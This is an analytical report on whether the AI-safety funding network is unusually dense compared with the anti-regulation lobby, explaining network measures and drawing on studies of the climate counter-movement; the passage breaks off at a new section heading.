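# Comparing the funding and personnel networks for and against AI regulation by the same measures

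## What is the charge that AI safety is one tight network, and why test it on both sides?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. In the United States, many of its donors, nonprofits and researchers have argued for binding rules on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Technology companies, venture capitalists and their political allies have fought most of those rules. Since 2023, critics of AI safety have also claimed that the field is unusually interconnected, with the same few donors and people behind most of its organisations. This report calls that claim the density charge.

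Network researchers call each party on the map a node, whether it is a donor, an organisation or a person. A tie is a recorded link between two nodes, such as a grant, a donation, a shared board member or a shared contractor. Density is the number of ties that exist divided by the number that could exist.

Some American political terms also come up throughout the dispute. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates but must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. Preemption means overriding state AI laws with a federal law or order.

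### The two sides

The AI safety network consists of donors, nonprofits, organisations linked to AI laboratories, and political groups that work to reduce severe AI risks or support binding rules for that purpose. Its best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Many people in the network belong to effective altruism or have ties to it. This movement uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. The people they supported found work in AI companies, universities,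 think tanks and the federal government. The network also has a political wing. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), on the condition that none of it is used to influence elections (Anthropic 2026). Public First Action does not discuss its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, which is broadly friendly to the cause, criticises this policy.

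The opposing network consists of companies, investors, political committees, trade associations and think tanks that work against new binding AI rules, or for a federal law overriding state rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing members of Congress who support lighter regulation. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. "Opposing" refers to what these groups work against, and many of their members would not choose the label. The groups describe themselves as favouring one national standard. Build American AI, the advocacy group attached to Leading the Future, launched a $10 million campaign for what a CNBC report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy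 Is Brewing*, called a "uniform national AI policy".

### Politico's fellows

The charge reached a wide audience in 2023 through Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused on Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022 to place technology fellows in government. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

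Politico also listed grants and personal connections. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and $15.5 million to the think tank RAND in the spring of 2023 alone. An Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's chief executive had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up as part of its governance.

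These ties are real, and Politico documented them well. Spokespeople for Open Philanthropy and Horizon mostly disputed their meaning. Horizon's director said that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Politico gave no counts to compare the ties with. Both organisations pointed to other programmes that pay for congressional technology fellows, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but the story has no numbers for either. Its comparisons come from interviews. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, likened the network to the one that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington, saying "It's the same playbook". If he is right, the pattern is less unusual than the headline suggests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the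 effective altruists "much more coordinated" than the groups worried about bias and privacy. That may well be true, but it compares them with a loose civil-rights alliance, not with the industry lobby.

Another problem with building a map this way is that it guarantees a dense network. Horizon, RAND, CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI all appear in the story because Open Philanthropy gave them money. If a shared donor counts as a link, all 15 possible pairs among those six are linked, for a density of 100%. A list of organisations that Andreessen Horowitz has paid would produce the same figure.

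A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, refers to a "dense network" of congressional and agency staffers, and one interviewee calls the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Neither phrase is based on a density calculation. Politico, a commercial news company that the German publisher Axel Springer bought in 2021, also reported on the opposing lobby in 2024.

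### Weiss-Blatt's map and Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, tried to cover the whole field instead of one funder. In *2024*, a review of the year for the technology blog Techdirt, she put the money from effective altruism at $1.6 billion and the number of organisations in the hundreds. She called the field "top-down" rather than grassroots. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she held three donors responsible for the spread of these organisations: Moskovitz, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

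An endnote to the Techdirt piece shows where 90% of the $1.6 billion comes from. About $780 million is Open Philanthropy's grants in three categories, two of which cover global catastrophic risks in general. Another $665 million is one cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules. That figure is what the institute received from converting the tokens, not what it spent on AI policy. The donation did not come from Open Philanthropy, the donor at the centre of the charge, which accounts for just under half of Weiss-Blatt's total. That is still a very large share for one funder.

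Weiss-Blatt's work is the most systematic of the main versions of the charge. It supports a claim about where the money comes from but is weaker on how the organisations connect. Her map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and a common funder or vocabulary does not show that they coordinate. Neither article contains a density figure or a matching map of the other side. Reletter's directory entry, *AI PANIC*, lists her newsletter as free to read. Individual writers do not file the public tax returns that nonprofits must, so little else about her own funding can be checked.

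In a November 2025 post on X, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's mapping and its estimate of more than $1 billion. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He took this as a sign that "propaganda money" had reshaped American opinion. The poll can't show that, because nobody in the exchange measured what safety donors or AI companies' marketing departments spent in either country.

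Open Philanthropy replied that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed, though he had no measurement either. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Any fair map of the dispute would place Sacks himself in the opposing network. By the spring of 2026 he had left the White House post and launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

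### The $43 billion figure

The largest figure in the debate comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a populist-conservative 501(c)(4) in Washington. The figure adds together very different kinds of money. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, describes a "small network" of effective altruist megadonors and people behind Anthropic, and calls for "aggressive federal preemption".

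| Figure in the executive summary | What it covers | Spent or pledged | Limited to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | All giving by the donors it names | Spent | No |
| $3.9 billion | Coefficient Giving's grants | Spent | No |
| Over $611 million | Combined political giving | Spent | No |
| $37.8 billion | Public commitments, chiefly by Anthropic's co-founders | Pledged | No |

Pledges make up about 86% of the total. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes them as a promise by the seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity, so their dollar value changes with the share price. Buzzetti's claim that this money will flow to groups that oppose preemption is a forecast.

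Most of the money already spent did not go to AI safety either. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research, and the $3.9 billion is close to the $4 billion that InfluenceWatch says the organization has directed to all causes since its founding. The summary has no breakdown by cause. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Weiss-Blatt's broader count was $780 million. Those sums are roughly 9% and 20% of the $3.9 billion. Both estimates are older than the Bull Moose total, so the true share is probably higher by now, but it is still far from all of the money.

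The political figures are also inconsistent. In the summary, 99.8% of the $611 million in combined political giving went to Democrats. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti applies the same 99.8% only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. He also writes that the entire $6 billion supported "Democrats and left-wing causes", although that total includes money for malaria nets. The summary's list of organisations includes the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which serve many progressive causes. Adding them makes the network bigger without showing that it is a network about AI. Neither text reports the network's density, or any figure for the companies and super PACs on the other side.

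The Bull Moose Project is tiny. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Bull Moose Project Inc*, shows revenue of $120,866 and one paid officer, with the donors' names withheld. The group added an operations director, a senior adviser and four fellows in 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). Pixel Envy reports that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a hub for Trump-allied nonprofits. That institute took in $36.3 million in 2022, more than 62% of it from four anonymous donors, according to *Anonymous donations provide big payday for Trump-allied election deniers’ group*, by the watchdog group CREW. None of this proves that AI companies paid for the report, and without the Bull Moose Project's donor names, the question stays open. In the same quarterly update, the group applauds an antitrust bill aimed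 at the largest technology platforms, which is an odd position for an industry front.

By September 2026 the charge had reached the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo circulating there for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. In it, a Trump political adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the family and professional ties around the Amodei siblings "The Anthropic knot". Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance the company from effective altruism; Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Bass (2026) made the density charge directly on X, describing an "Anthropic Network" whose people "just shuffle between organizations". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks on the movement as a way for opponents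 of regulation to discredit worry about AI before it turns into law.

### Why the charge needs a base rate

"Unusually interconnected" is a comparative claim, so checking it requires a base rate for how common dominant donors, shared staff and overlapping boards are in political networks generally. Finding a handful of donors behind AI safety would be strong evidence for the critics if only one in ten policy campaigns depended on so few, but very weak evidence if nine in ten did. None of the critics has supplied that base rate, and the grants and marriages that Politico listed can't substitute for it.

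The opposing network is the obvious first comparison because it works on the same bills, in the same country and years, and under the same disclosure laws. Some of its members also make the charge against AI safety. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing AI doomerism. His organisation also belongs to an ecosystem, whose nodes and ties can be counted by the same rules. A clearly denser AI safety network would support the critics' charge, which they have so far only asserted. If the opposing network is equally dense or denser, AI safety can't be called "unusually" tight, at least in this comparison.

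Comparing the two AI networks with each other can't show what is typical, since both could be unusual for American politics. That is a reason to add a third case, the organisations that fought mandatory limits on carbon emissions, whose network sociologists have already mapped from tax returns and other public records.

Some objections to AI safety's influence don't require a comparison with the other side. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Whether he is right doesn't depend on how many other funders support such fellows.

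## What does network density measure, and when can two networks be compared?

Network density is the share of possible ties that exist. Among n organisations there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so L ties give a density of 2L/(n(n − 1)). For example, ten organisations form 45 pairs, so nine ties among them give a density of 0.2. Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio, in *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, interpret density as the probability that two nodes picked at random have a tie.

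That formula suits ties that run directly from one organisation to another. Most public records about political groups instead link two kinds of node. A tax return links a foundation to a nonprofit, and a list of directors links a person to a company. Researchers call a network two-mode when every tie joins one kind of node to the other. The sociologists Robert Brulle and Justin Farrell both used such data to map the organisations that opposed climate policy. F funders and R recipients can have at most F × R ties, so the density of a two-mode network is L/(F × R).

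Mixing up the two formulas can change the measured density by about a factor of two. Borgatti and Everett (1997), in *Network analysis of 2-mode data*, use a classic record of which of 18 women attended which of 14 social events. The ordinary formula gives a density of 0.18, but its denominator includes ties between two women and between two events, which attendance can't produce. Dividing instead by the 18 × 14 possible ties between women and events gives about 0.35. Using one formula for AI safety and the other for its opponents could therefore make one network look about twice as dense as the other when their densities are the same.

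### Turning shared funders into ties

To test a claim like the density charge, researchers usually turn the two-mode network into a network of organisations alone by linking any two that share a funder or a person. This step, called projection, is standard in research on company boards. *The structure and function of complex networks* explains that two boards "interlock" if they share a member.

Projection can change a network's density, as in this example with two funders and five recipients. The large funder supports all five recipients, and the small funder supports one of them. Six of the ten possible grants exist, so the two-mode density is 0.6. Projection ties recipients that share a funder, so the large funder's grants tie all ten pairs of recipients and the density becomes 1.0. Without the large funder, no two recipients share a funder, and the projected density falls to 0.

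The number of ties grows much faster than the number of grants. A funder with d recipients creates d(d − 1)/2 ties among them, or 45 for ten recipients and 4,950 for a hundred. In a file-sharing network that Latapy and colleagues examined, about 56 million links between users and files became more than 10 billion links between files. They warn that a projection can be very dense even when the original network is not.

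Projection also discards information about how much the density depends on any one funder. If the two funders were replaced with ten small ones, each supporting a different pair of the five recipients, the projected density would still be 1.0, but losing any one funder would lower it only to 0.9. A critic who says that one billionaire holds a field together is describing the network with the large funder, which has the same density as the network of ten small ones. A fair comparison therefore has to include each side's density after removing its largest funder.

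A shared funder is also weak evidence that two organisations work together. Borgatti and Everett point out that two women could attend the same series of large events and never meet. They suggest treating the overlap as a sign that a tie could develop. Similarly, two grantees of a foundation with hundreds of grantees may never have had any contact.

Density also does not show influence. In *Network Effects Research*, Medina, Siciliano and colleagues (2021) reviewed two decades of public administration studies on whether a network's shape affects results. Some researchers treat density as a sign of trust and cooperation. But for 40% of the 223 hypotheses in the review, the researchers offered no social theory or structural argument for the predicted effect.

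### Money and go-betweens

A $5,000 grant and a $50 million grant each add one tie, so density doesn't reflect the amounts given. Funder concentration does so most simply as the largest donor's share of the money. A fuller measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of every donor's share. It equals 1 if one donor gives all the money and 0.1 if ten donors give equal amounts.

In Weiss-Blatt's total for AI safety, for example, Open Philanthropy accounts for 49% and the cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute for 42%. The squares of those two shares alone sum to 0.41. Excluding the cryptocurrency donation, which was not spending on AI policy, lowers the total but raises Open Philanthropy's share to 83% and the sum of squares to about 0.7.

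Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. A node's score is the fraction of the shortest paths between two other nodes that pass through it, averaged over all pairs of other nodes. In a network of n nodes, node i scores Σ s(i)/s divided by (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, where s is the number of shortest paths between a pair and s(i) is the number that pass through i. Scores run from 0 to 1. Medina and colleagues list betweenness as one of the two most common measures of brokerage, which means connecting parties that have no direct tie to each other.

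In the example with two funders, the large funder lies on the shortest path for 14 of the 15 pairs of other nodes, a betweenness score of 0.93. The recipient with two funders scores 0.33, because every path to the small funder runs through it. All the other nodes score 0. After projection, every recipient has a direct tie to every other, so all five score 0, including the one that connected the two funders. It is therefore better to calculate betweenness on the two-mode network.

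### Larger networks look sparser

If 50 recipients each have two funders out of a possible 10, the network has 100 of 500 possible ties, a density of 0.2. If 100 recipients each have two funders out of a possible 20, the network has 200 of 2,000 possible ties, a density of 0.1. The second network is half as dense, even though each recipient still has two funders.

The same thing happens with direct ties. Medina and colleagues calculate that if every member of a network has two ties, the density is 0.22 with ten members and 0.02 with a hundred. As a network grows, its members can't easily keep up ties with the same percentage of the others. Size and density also limit the values that other measures can take. *Comparing Social Networks* (Faust, 2006) compares 51 networks, including friendships between people and fights between animals, with densities from 0.02 to 0.86. Density and simple features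 of pairs explained most of the similarity in the networks' patterns of ties among three members.

The side of the AI dispute with the shorter list of organisations will tend to look more densely connected. Reporting the average number of funders per organisation next to the density makes this effect easy to spot.

Projection does not remove the effect of size. If each of the 50 recipients drew its two funders at random from the 10, about 38% of pairs of recipients would be expected to share a funder. With 100 recipients and 20 funders, the figure would be about 19%. This overlap would arise without any coordination, so a critic who found that 38% of pairs of AI safety groups shared a donor might have found only what chance would produce.

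### What chance would produce

Researchers deal with this by building null models, which are randomised versions of a network that show what a measure would be by chance. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (Neal, Cadieux and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. A researcher calculates the measure for the real network, shuffles the ties while holding some features fixed, and calculates it again. Repeating the shuffle hundreds or thousands of times gives a range of chance values. If only 2% of the shuffled networks score as high as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real network's score.

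Company boards show that a raw figure can mislead. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* covers the directors of 914 of the largest American companies in 1999. If two people each sat on a board with the same third person, the chance that they also sat on a board with each other was 0.588. The predicted figure for a random network with the same spread of seats per director and members per board was almost the same, 0.590, so the high figure is not evidence of a clique. People on the same board are all colleagues of one another, so boards of about ten members produce many trios of mutual colleagues on their own.

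*Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* also reports patterns that chance does not explain. Directors with many seats tended to sit with other directors who had many seats, and more boards than expected had very many or very few interlocks. The network of physicists who wrote papers together had a clustering coefficient of 0.452, compared with 0.192 expected by chance. Comparing a network with a null model can therefore support a claim that its members are unusually close, as well as undermine one.

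The same caution applies to a single pair. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compared social media accounts from a Cuban information operation. Two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under 1% of random draws produced that much similarity for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair. Very active accounts use so many hashtags that some overlap by chance, and organisations with very long donor lists will share donors for the same reason.

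Deciding what to hold fixed is the hard part. The example with two funders and five recipients is small enough to work out every possible shuffle:

| What the shuffle holds fixed | Possible networks | Share in which all ten pairs have a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total number of grants | 210 | 4.8% |
| The number of funders each recipient has | 16 | 12.5% |
| The number of recipients each funder has | 5 | 100% |
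| Both sets of numbers | 1 | 100% |

If the shuffle fixes only the number of grants, a projected density of 1.0 just passes the usual 5% threshold for a surprising result. If the shuffle also fixes how many recipients each funder has, the same density is inevitable. Both results are correct, because a funder who supports every recipient is unlikely to arise by chance, but once one exists, every pair of recipients shares a funder.

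The density charge combines these two matters. One claim is that a few donors dominate, which funder concentration measures directly. The other is that the organisations are more interconnected than a few big donors alone would make them. Testing this second claim requires a shuffle that holds both sets of numbers fixed, on both sides of the dispute. Even then, a null result may mean little, because there are few ways to rearrange the grants if one donor funds nearly everyone. In the last row of the table, only one network is possible.

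Neal and colleagues say that loose shuffles tend to exaggerate patterns, while very strict ones can hide real patterns. They also warn that a researcher could pick whichever shuffle gives the desired answer. Anyone comparing the two AI networks should choose a shuffle before seeing the results, or publish the results of several.

Null models can also be used to remove ties from a projection. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) compares methods for keeping only the ties that are stronger than chance would predict. One use is to infer alliances between legislators from the bills they sponsor together, since politicians may have reasons to misrepresent their real alliances. Different null models can leave different sets of ties, so there is no single correct result.

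### Rules for choosing organisations

None of these methods helps if the two lists of organisations were compiled under different rules. Network researchers call the choice of whom and what to include the boundary specification problem. Kossinets's *Effects of missing data in social networks* gives a seven-person example in which leaving out one person cuts the average number of ties by about a quarter. It also cites a warning from research on criminal networks that fuzzy boundaries make even density "almost meaningless".

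The map should include an organisation if it has taken a recorded position on preemption or on a named bill, such as California's SB 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The position determines the organisation's side, so one that supports one bill and opposes another can appear on a different side for each. Their funders and directors are the second kind of node, and are included whether or not they have said anything about AI.

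Choosing organisations by their funder, as Politico did, determines the result in advance when a shared funder counts as a tie. Suppose 40 organisations support binding rules, one foundation funds ten of them, and no others share a funder. The ten grantees have 45 ties, out of 780 possible pairs among all 40 organisations, so the density is 0.06. A critic who starts from the foundation's list of grants will find only those ten, and a density of 1.0. To avoid a similar distortion, Roytburg and Miller (2025) did not follow network links to find papers for their co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

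Leaving out organisations without ties is a less noticeable form of the same error. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) describes how researchers often keep only the nodes with a minimum number of ties when a network is large. If four of ten organisations all have ties to one another and the other six have none, the density is 6/45, or 0.13. Leaving out the six raises it to 1.0. The networks on both sides therefore have to include organisations with no known ties.

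A conduct rule leaves out research groups that never comment on legislation, even if they receive a large part of a safety donor's money, and companies that lobby without leaving a public record. But it helps classify organizations with financial links to both sides. OpenAI, for example, received a grant from Open Philanthropy, and its co-founder donated to Leading the Future, so its statements on particular bills are a better guide to where it belongs than its financial links.

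### Rules for counting ties and money

A comparison must also count the same kinds of tie on both sides. Politico's account of AI safety included grants, a board seat and a marriage. A map of the opposing network based only on campaign donations would miss most of the equivalent links. Suppose each side has ten organisations, with nine pairs that share a donor and nine other pairs that share a director. Counting both kinds of tie on one side gives a density of 0.4, while counting only shared donors on the other gives 0.2.

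However, missing data can also make a network look more clustered than it is. Kossinets found this by using records of physics papers to test what happens when some of the settings in which people meet are left out. Missing papers differ from secret donors, but the result is a reason not to assume that gaps bias every measure in the same direction. Undisclosed donors do make projected density look lower, because a 501(c)(4) that hides its donors may have the same backers as ten other groups and still appear to share none.

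Corporate budgets are even harder to compare. A foundation that pays ten nonprofits to work on AI policy creates 45 projected ties. A technology company that employs the same people in its own policy department creates none, although it has far more control over them than a foundation has over its grantees. Density therefore partly reflects how people divide their work among legal entities. This would make AI safety look more tightly connected than a company-led lobby of the same size, and no formula fully corrects for it. The best available check is to compare funder concentration too, counting corporate spending on AI policy in the total.

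Both networks have to cover the same period because ties accumulate. If there are ten funders and each recipient gains one new funder a year, the two-mode density is 0.2 after two years and 0.8 after eight. Comparing a decade of AI safety grants with super PAC donations from one election would make AI safety look denser simply because its records cover more years. The map should also use the dates of the ties themselves, so that a director who left one board before joining another does not count as sitting on both.

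Both networks also need the same rule for counting affiliates. Five organisations with no ties between them have a density of 0. If one of them registers as three legal entities with the same director, there are seven nodes and three ties among 21 pairs, so the density rises to 0.14 although only the paperwork has changed. The simplest solution is to merge entities under common control, such as a super PAC and the advocacy group its organisers run. A grantee with its own board and other sources of money should stay separate, even if a foundation helped to create it. Merging one side's affiliates and splitting the other's would bias the comparison.

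The last rule is to count only the AI part of the budget when an organisation works on many issues. Counting the whole budget inflates both the total and the concentration. Suppose one donor gives $100 million, of which $10 million is for AI, and ten other donors each give $2 million, all for AI. Counting only the AI money gives the large donor a 33% share and a sum of squared shares of 0.16. Counting whole budgets raises these figures to 83% and 0.70. Putting all $3.9 billion of Coefficient Giving's grants into an AI total would make the same mistake, as would counting everything that a trade association spends on tax, trade and AI as money against AI rules.

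Organisations with many interests can also distort density. A large think tank may have hundreds of donors, most of whom gave for reasons unrelated to AI, and through them it will share a funder with almost every other organisation. If only one side has such think tanks, these links will raise its density. The cleanest approach is to count grants whose stated purpose is AI. General support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, needs a separate estimate.

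If the records don't break a budget down by issue, the whole budget is an upper limit on what was spent on AI regulation, and any lower estimate should use the same method for both sides. Brulle had this problem when he added up the income of organisations that opposed climate policy, because many were conservative think tanks that also worked on other issues.

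## How did researchers map the organisations that opposed climate policy?

Sociologists use the term "climate counter-movement" for the American organisations that fought mandatory limits on carbon emissions. A counter-movement forms in reaction to a social movement and fights it over the same policies. The climate counter-movement includes coal companies, electric utilities, trade associations, conservative think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, warn against treating these organisations as a single body rather than an "amalgam of loosely coordinated groups". Stanford University (2025) reports that a worldwide study found such organisations had one thing in common, their reaction to government climate policies.

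When this framework is applied to AI, groups that want binding rules are the movement and groups that resist them are the counter-movement. These labels are based on which side reacted to the other. They can't be used to tell which side has more money or closer ties, and most of the climate researchers mapped only one side.

### Grants from foundations

Robert Brulle, then at Drexel University, published the first large funding map in *Institutionalizing delay* (2014). He listed 118 organisations in the counter-movement against climate policy and found tax data for 91 of them. In foundation records and tax returns, he found 5,299 grants to those 91, worth $558 million, from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010. According to *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, Drexel's announcement of the study, the largest and most consistent donors were conservative foundations that promote free-market ideas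 in many fields, such as the Searle Freedom Trust and the Sarah Scaife Foundation.

Brulle found that the foundations and their grantees formed one connected network with a stable density. This doesn't show that the network was unusually dense, because one foundation with enough grantees can connect them all, and density can be stable at any level. The published totals of 140 foundations and 91 organisations give 12,740 possible pairs, and there were about 660 grants in an average year. Even if every grant in a year had gone to a different pair, the two-mode density would have been only about 0.05.

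Brulle's diagram of the network in 2010 probably makes it look denser than it was. The diagram shows only foundations that gave 1% or more of the total, and the smaller donors it leaves out probably had fewer grantees.

In *Obstructing action*, Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for 2003 to 2018 with more sources. They found 49,354 grants, worth $2.65 billion, from 3,787 foundations to 116 organisations. By the same arithmetic, the density in an average year could be no higher than about 0.007, a seventh of the earlier ceiling. The ceiling fell because they had found thousands more funders, and each one adds over a hundred possible ties but usually few real ones. The researchers describe the counter-movement's size and composition as remarkably consistent. A researcher who searched much harder for AI safety's donors than for its opponents' donors could get a difference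 this large even if the networks did not really differ.

The team started with 508 candidate organisations, drawn from earlier studies, a list of climate denial groups and two networks of free-market think tanks. It then checked whether each one had engaged with climate change and removed the 380, about three-quarters, that had not. Belonging to the conservative movement was therefore not enough for an organisation to be included.

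Money in the resulting network was very concentrated. The top 1% of foundations (about 38) gave 67% of the grant money, and the top 10% gave 94%. Seven organisations received half of the grant money. The three largest recipients were the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution.

These percentages cover only the grants that the team could trace. The organisations received $9.77 billion in contributions over the period, 74% of it from sources that nobody could identify. The top 1% of foundations gave about 18% of all contributions. The true figure is close to that if the unidentified money came from small donors, but could be as high as 91% if it came from the people behind the same 38 foundations. The public record therefore fits both the claim that a few donors controlled the counter-movement and the claim that it had broad support.

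### Donor-advised funds

Some donors stay anonymous even when a grant is public, because they give through a donor-advised fund. This is a charity that takes in money from many donors and passes it on to the organisations those donors recommend. The tax return names the fund as the giver. In Brulle's 2014 study, the share of foundation funding that came from two such funds, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, rose from 3.3% in 2003 to 23.7% in 2010.

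Drexel University noted that this rise coincided with a retreat by two well-known corporate donors. The ExxonMobil Foundation and foundations affiliated with Koch Industries, an oil and manufacturing conglomerate, funded the counter-movement heavily until 2007, and Brulle found no publicly traceable contributions from them after that. Their money may have moved into Donors Trust, but the timing is the only evidence for that here. Brulle and colleagues still list the Koch family foundations among the dominant funders for 2003 to 2018 as a whole.

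A Philanthropy Daily critique of this literature objected that DonorsTrust discloses every grant it makes. That is correct, and it is why researchers could map the fund's grants. The critique also argued that a comparable study of environmental groups would have to include the Tides Foundation, a progressive fund that served as a model for DonorsTrust and was about ten times larger. This is fair, because researchers who treat anonymous giving as suspicious should count it on both sides.

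Donor-advised funds also distort network measures, either by adding false ties or by hiding real ones. If ten unconnected donors each support a different think tank, no two think tanks share a donor. But if all ten donors give through the same fund, the think tanks appear to share one, and projection creates 45 ties. The opposite error occurs if one billionaire supports all ten think tanks, giving to five directly and to the other five through the fund. The map then shows two donors with five grantees each, 20 ties instead of 45, and no link between the two groups. The safest course is to calculate density and concentration with and without such funds, and report both results.

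### The $900 million figure

The best-known number from Brulle's 2014 study is the combined income of the 91 organisations, just over $900 million a year. This income covered all their work, including on taxes, welfare and telecommunications. Drexel's announcement said that not all of it went to climate work, but others often omitted this caveat. The Guardian's headline said that conservative groups spent $1 billion a year fighting action on climate change, which the newspaper later softened to "up to $1bn". The MacArthur Foundation (2018), itself a funder of climate work, repeated the near-billion figure in an annual report, although it mentioned "other issues".

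The most detailed criticism of Brulle's total is Capital Research Center's *Climate Dollars*, from 2017. The center is on Brulle's list of counter-movement organisations and discloses that it has received money from Exxon and Koch-related philanthropies, but some of its objections are good. It found that Brulle had counted all the income of a rural electricity cooperative in Colorado, which came from supplying power to its members and made up more than 21% of his total. The center also estimated that at most 5% to 6% of the organisations' spending in 2010 went to engaging the public on climate science. That test is narrow. It would count none of the spending of a think tank that accepts the science but campaigns against a carbon cap on economic grounds, even though opposition to such limits defines the counter-movement.

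Brulle and colleagues later made their own estimate. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites and trained a topic model on a sample of 20,000. This statistical method sorts documents by which words tend to appear together. For each organisation and year, the team multiplied the share of documents mainly about climate or energy by that year's spending. The result was about $36 million a year, compared with $616 million in total contributions. The paper gives the climate share as about 8%, though $36 million is closer to 6% of $616 million.

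Brulle and his harshest critic arrived at similar shares. The estimate is about 4% of the $900 million reported in headlines, partly because the later study left out trade associations. This method is far better than counting whole budgets, but it is still rough. It counts a blog post as much as a book, and an organisation that spends most of its money on private meetings will look less active than one that publishes every day.

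The method also showed that the largest fifth of the organisations supplied about 60% of the climate spending, even though only 8.3% of their documents were about climate or energy. Their budgets were so large that they spent more on this side interest than smaller specialists such as the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow spent in total. A map that included only dedicated climate groups would have missed most of the spending.

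Sorting organisations by their position was also difficult. Capital Research Center pointed out that scholars at the American Enterprise Institute had argued for a carbon tax, and said the institute should therefore come off the list. Removing it would drop one of the three largest grant recipients, but keeping it treats a think tank whose staff disagreed as if it had one view. Think tanks that publish on both sides of an AI bill will raise the same problem, and researchers can at least report whether the results change without them.

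### Coalitions

Brulle also mapped the counter-movement through membership of coalitions, which companies and associations form to campaign together against particular policies. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil…* (2019) summarises the study, which covered twelve coalitions between 1989 and 2015. The coalitions had more than 2,000 members, and Brulle treated the 179 that belonged to several of them as the core.

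This map has a different centre from the map of grants. The coal, rail and steel sector was especially influential, with the National Mining Association and the Association of American Railroads among its leading members. Electric utilities such as Southern Company were also prominent, while conservative movement organisations were more peripheral. In the grant data, conservative think tanks are at the centre and coal companies don't appear, because they don't apply to foundations for money. Both maps are accurate, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of who ran the opposition to climate policy.

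Brulle selected the 179 core organisations because they belonged to more than one coalition, so their overlapping memberships aren't evidence that the network was dense. Many members of a large coalition may also have done nothing together except put their names on the same letterhead.

### People who connect organisations

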